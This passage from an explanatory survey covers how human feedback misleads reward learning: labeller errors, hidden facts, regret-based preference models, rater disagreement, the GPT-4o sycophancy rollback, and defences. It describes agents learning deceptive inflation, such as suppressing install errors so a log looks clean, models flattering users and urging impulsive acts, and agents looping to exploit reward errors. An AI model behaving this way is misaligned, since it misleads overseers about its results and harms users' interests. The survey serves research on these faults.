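Slips do more harm when they are more common for some options than for others. A near-collision that lasts a fraction of a second is easy to miss. If 40% of the answers about such clips are wrong, the 90% preference for the safe clip falls to 58%, and the reward gap shrinks to 0.32. If 75% of people prefer the faster of two safe clips and answer without slips, the reward gap for speed is 1.1. A robot that adds up these rewards may accept a near-collision to save time. In DROPJ's tests, wrong answers also did far more damage in comparisons that involved an unsafe clip. Tests that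 add the same random noise everywhere, like HuGE's, cover only the mildest of the four faults.

### Misjudging what the agent can do

Collecting more answers does not average out a systematic error. If 60% of raters share the same misconception, a thousand answers only increase the reward model's confidence in it.

People can make such errors when they misjudge the agent's skill. On the cliff grid, the edge route is best for a robot that never slips but a bad choice for one that often does. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, on a seven-by-seven grid with two cliff squares. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate that training could not change. A program supplied the preferences, using either the true rate or a different one.

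| Agent's random moves | Average return if the labeller assumes none | Average return if the labeller assumes the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When the labeller overestimated a clumsy agent, the agent walked close to the cliff and often fell. Underestimating the agent also lowered the return, from 7.92 to 3.47, when the labeller assumed 50% random moves and the agent made none. Matching the labeller's belief to the agent's ability tends to help, but not reliably, since the accurate belief did worse in the 10% row.

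Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs affect their preferences. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people, and everyone compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). However, the effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative clips of the current policy, including its failures, before they answer.

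### What the camera leaves out

When people compare a clip of a fast robot that collides with a clip of a slower robot that doesn't, perhaps 90% prefer the slower one if they can see the collision. Perhaps only 20% do if the camera hides it, because they see only that the other robot is faster. The gap in learned reward then changes from 2.2 in favour of the safe clip to 1.4 in favour of the collision, and more labels from the same camera view only make the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

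Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from such feedback. In their model, the person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the returns they expect given that belief. The standard algorithm assumes that the person saw everything. With enough comparisons, it learns

apparent return = average of the true returns of everything the person thinks may have happened, weighted by how likely they think it is

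and trains the agent to maximise that.

Lang and colleagues prove that if an agent trained this way falls short of the truly best policy, it must do at least one of two things compared with that policy. In **deceptive inflation**, it raises its apparent return by making people overestimate its results more. In **overjustification**, it gives up true return to stop people underestimating it, like a student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan next week's. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

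One of their examples is an agent that installs software while a person sees only the log. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a failure with the error message suppressed is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. An empty log could mean a suppressed failure or no attempt. If the person thinks these are equally likely, they value an empty log at −3, which is better than a visible error, so the agent learns to suppress errors. If the person is 90% sure that an empty log means a suppressed failure, they value it at −5.4, and the agent no longer gains by suppressing errors. But when an installation will almost certainly fail, the best choice is not to try. Because that also leaves an empty log, which this person rates below a visible failure, the agent makes the pointless attempt.

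An algorithm that accounts for what a person can see and believes may be able to correct for their misleading feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases. The standard algorithm chose the wrong action in all four, and the corrected one chose the best action in three. In the fourth, people's comparisons did not contain enough information to identify the best action. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons reveal only an average value for the two, and a reward that favours suppression fits them perfectly. The comparisons were also insufficient in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

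These tests gave the algorithm the exact beliefs of a simulated person, but a real person's beliefs have to be estimated. Small errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the learned return, though this has been proved only for cases where the comparisons contain enough information. People also don't form a belief about every detail of a complicated environment, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a belief by how strongly the person thinks certain features are present. It also doesn't require an exact model, only one flexible enough to represent the person's true belief.

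### When the algorithm misreads a preference

One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car that was about to crash swerves away and only scrapes the wall. Only the second car loses points during its clip, but most people would probably prefer the second clip. An algorithm that explains preferences by the sum of the rewards in each clip would have to treat scraping a wall as good or speeding towards one as bad in itself.

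Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge decisions by their **regret**. The regret of a step is the best return available before the action minus the best return still available after taking it:

regret = best possible return from the state − best possible return after the action

In a corridor where an agent loses 1 point per step, a clip of it taking two steps towards the goal and a clip of it taking two steps away both have a summed reward of −2. A model based on summed reward therefore predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret is 0 for walking towards the goal and 4 for walking away, because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to get back. Using regret instead of summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the clip where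 the agent walks towards the goal.

Equal-length comparisons cannot detect a constant added to the reward for every step. Using regret also removes this weakness, because a constant that changes which decisions are best also changes their regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

To see which model describes people better, they taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The two models therefore typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57% and 54%, a modest gain. With few preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often, but with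 about 180 or more, rewards learned with either model always did. The participants knew the true reward, which people who teach a real agent usually can't write down.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains how the usual model can succeed even if it describes people worse than a regret-based model does. When preferences are based on regret but an algorithm assumes they are based on summed rewards, the algorithm learns negative regret and uses it as a reward. Ideally, every best action then earns 0 and every other action earns less. A perfect potential function would produce the same reward, so the mistake leaves the best policies unchanged and can even speed up learning.

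But the learned numbers are never exact. If the errors add up to a small gain around some loop, an agent without discounting can earn more by repeating that loop forever than by finishing. If every loop loses points, the agent tries to finish even in tasks where it should carry on. The misreading changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this rule predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those. Adding imaginary steps with zero reward after the end of each episode reduced the errors but didn't remove them.

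Later work has changed the regret model. Dandekar and colleagues replace the best possible behaviour in the formula with the behaviour that the person expects from this agent. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) labels each clip with the policy that produced it, because two clips may turn out differently due to their policies, and an algorithm without that information will treat the difference as random.

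Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied regret to chatbots. They compared their method, RePO, with DPO, which trains a language model directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and with KTO, which is based on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. With a four-billion-parameter model, RePO won 60.1% of the comparisons on the Arena-Hard test, DPO 44.5% and KTO 63.9%, though RePO beat KTO on some other tests. These results show that regret can be a useful training formula, but they provide little evidence about how people judge because the training preferences were synthetic.

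In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm, rather than the reverse. They taught one group of ten participants to compare clips by regret and another group of ten to compare them by summed reward. Both groups' answers matched the model they were taught better than untrained people's answers did. The regret group's answers also produced better rewards, but the summed-reward group's did not. When people learned the method in one game and then judged another, training in regret no longer had any effect, and participants reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question was much easier for everyone, but it had a significant effect only in some settings.

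### When raters disagree

A reward model trained on many people's answers usually has no information about who gave which answer, and it gives each option a single score that combines their views. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of options is equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by **Borda count**, an old voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

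Suppose 55% of people want a robot to drive fast, would accept a moderate speed, and like a slow speed least. The other 45% prefer a moderate speed, then a slow one, and find fast driving frightening.

| Speed | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 55% (to moderate) | 55% (to slow) | 55% |
| Moderate | 45% (to fast) | 100% (to slow) | 72.5% |
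| Slow | 45% (to fast) | 0% (to moderate) | 22.5% |

The robot learns to drive at a moderate speed, although a majority prefers fast. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a general tendency to favour compromises over polarising answers. The designer may want that for a robot that works among nervous people. But the result depends on which clips people see. Without the slow clips, fast wins by 55 to 45. People can also manipulate the result. If everyone who prefers fast ranks moderate last, fast wins with 55%, ahead of slow at 50% and moderate at 45%.

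Comparisons also don't show how much an option matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 point to 80% of users, while including it is worth 20 points to the rest. Including it is better by 3.2 points on average, but the comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one. Another of their theorems shows that no algorithm can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

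A reward model's score hides disagreement between raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's label. To show disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range did so for 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) instead makes the context of each judgement explicit, so that the designer can choose how to combine the different views.

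### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) defines sycophancy as seeking a user's approval at the expense of truth, safety or the model's proper role. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and quickly withdrew it because it was sycophantic. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

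For example, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count half as much as the main signal, the candid answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering one scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. The thumbs ratings may accurately record what users liked at that moment, but it is a mistake to treat them as a measure of what is good for users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

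OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on side-by-side preferences and the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it repeated the bias in the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

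OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so the size of the ratings' contribution is unknown.

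Later measurements show that the problem continued after that version. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used another language model to rate conversations with GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2. On average across both models and 30 tasks, the answers were flattering and agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), chatbots generally judged a piece of work more favourably when the user had said they liked it. A chatbot set up to be objective did this much less often than the others, but still did it sometimes.

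Not all users see sycophancy as a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of the online discussions it studied were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and that one user defended it as a legitimate therapeutic technique. Averaging users' ratings of sycophantic responses therefore mixes disagreements about values with errors about facts.

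### Matching the defence to the fault

| Defence | Random slips | Systematic errors | Hidden facts | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several raters | Cancels them out | Helps if raters err in different ways | No help if everyone has the same view | No help |
| Estimating each rater's reliability | Gives careful raters more weight | Helps if some questions have known answers | Little help | No help |
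| Asking about uncertain cases | Puts extra labels where they matter | Misses errors that everyone shares | Helps only if the person gets a better view | No help |
| Limiting optimisation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Testing outcomes that nobody labelled | Detects harmful results | Detects them | Detects them if the test measures the hidden fact | Detects them |

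Using several raters helps most when their mistakes are independent. In the 2025 Pref-GUIDE experiments, keeping 50 people's judgements separate until a final vote worked better in both mazes than pooling their comparisons. But if the camera view had hidden collisions from all 50, their agreement would not have been evidence that the agent avoided them.

**Estimating reliability** lets an algorithm give more weight to more accurate raters. If errors are independent, a rater who is right with probability C should get a weight of ln(C / (1 − C)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, about five times the 0.41 given to one who is right 60% of the time. Simple checks can also remove a lot of noise. In Dandekar and colleagues' driving study, only 146 of the 259 participants passed the quality checks, which included preferring normal driving to running a red light. Judging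 reliability by agreement with the majority is riskier, because the low-income students in the admissions example would look like the least reliable raters and the algorithm would discount them further.

**Asking about uncertain cases** means people label fewer cases, but the program needs a reliable way to measure uncertainty. A program that asks only when two scores are close would miss many of the disputed pairs in *Diverging Preferences*, because the reward models gave the two responses clearly different scores. Predicting a range of scores is a better way to decide when to ask. But the range will still be narrow if every rater is confidently wrong because a collision was hidden from them.

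**Limiting optimisation** works against all four faults because it doesn't depend on their cause. The usual method, which Kim and colleagues also build on, subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference policy:

objective = reward − alpha × divergence from the reference policy

For a single choice, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by exp(reward / alpha) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model flatters users 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores flattery 2 points above candour. Flattery then rises to 15% with alpha at 4, 45% with alpha at 1, and 99.7% with alpha at 0.25. The penalty holds back justified improvements just as strongly, and it offers no protection if the reference policy is already unsafe. Kim and colleagues' 2026 tests measured answer quality, not how well the penalty protects against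 wrong labels.

**Testing outcomes that nobody labelled** can reveal errors in the learned reward, whatever their cause. For a warehouse robot, this could mean counting dents in the shelves. In the 2026 comparison of automatic reward design, force measurements showed that a high-scoring care robot was pressing on a patient with more than 3,000 newtons, which video could not show. The tests before the GPT-4o release would have needed a similar measure, such as whether the model kept a correct answer when a user objected to it.

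Full inspections take a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of them with many quick ratings. If hidden collisions occur in 5% of clips, inspecting 60 clips from every angle gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they occur in 0.1% of clips, the same chance requires about 3,000 inspections.
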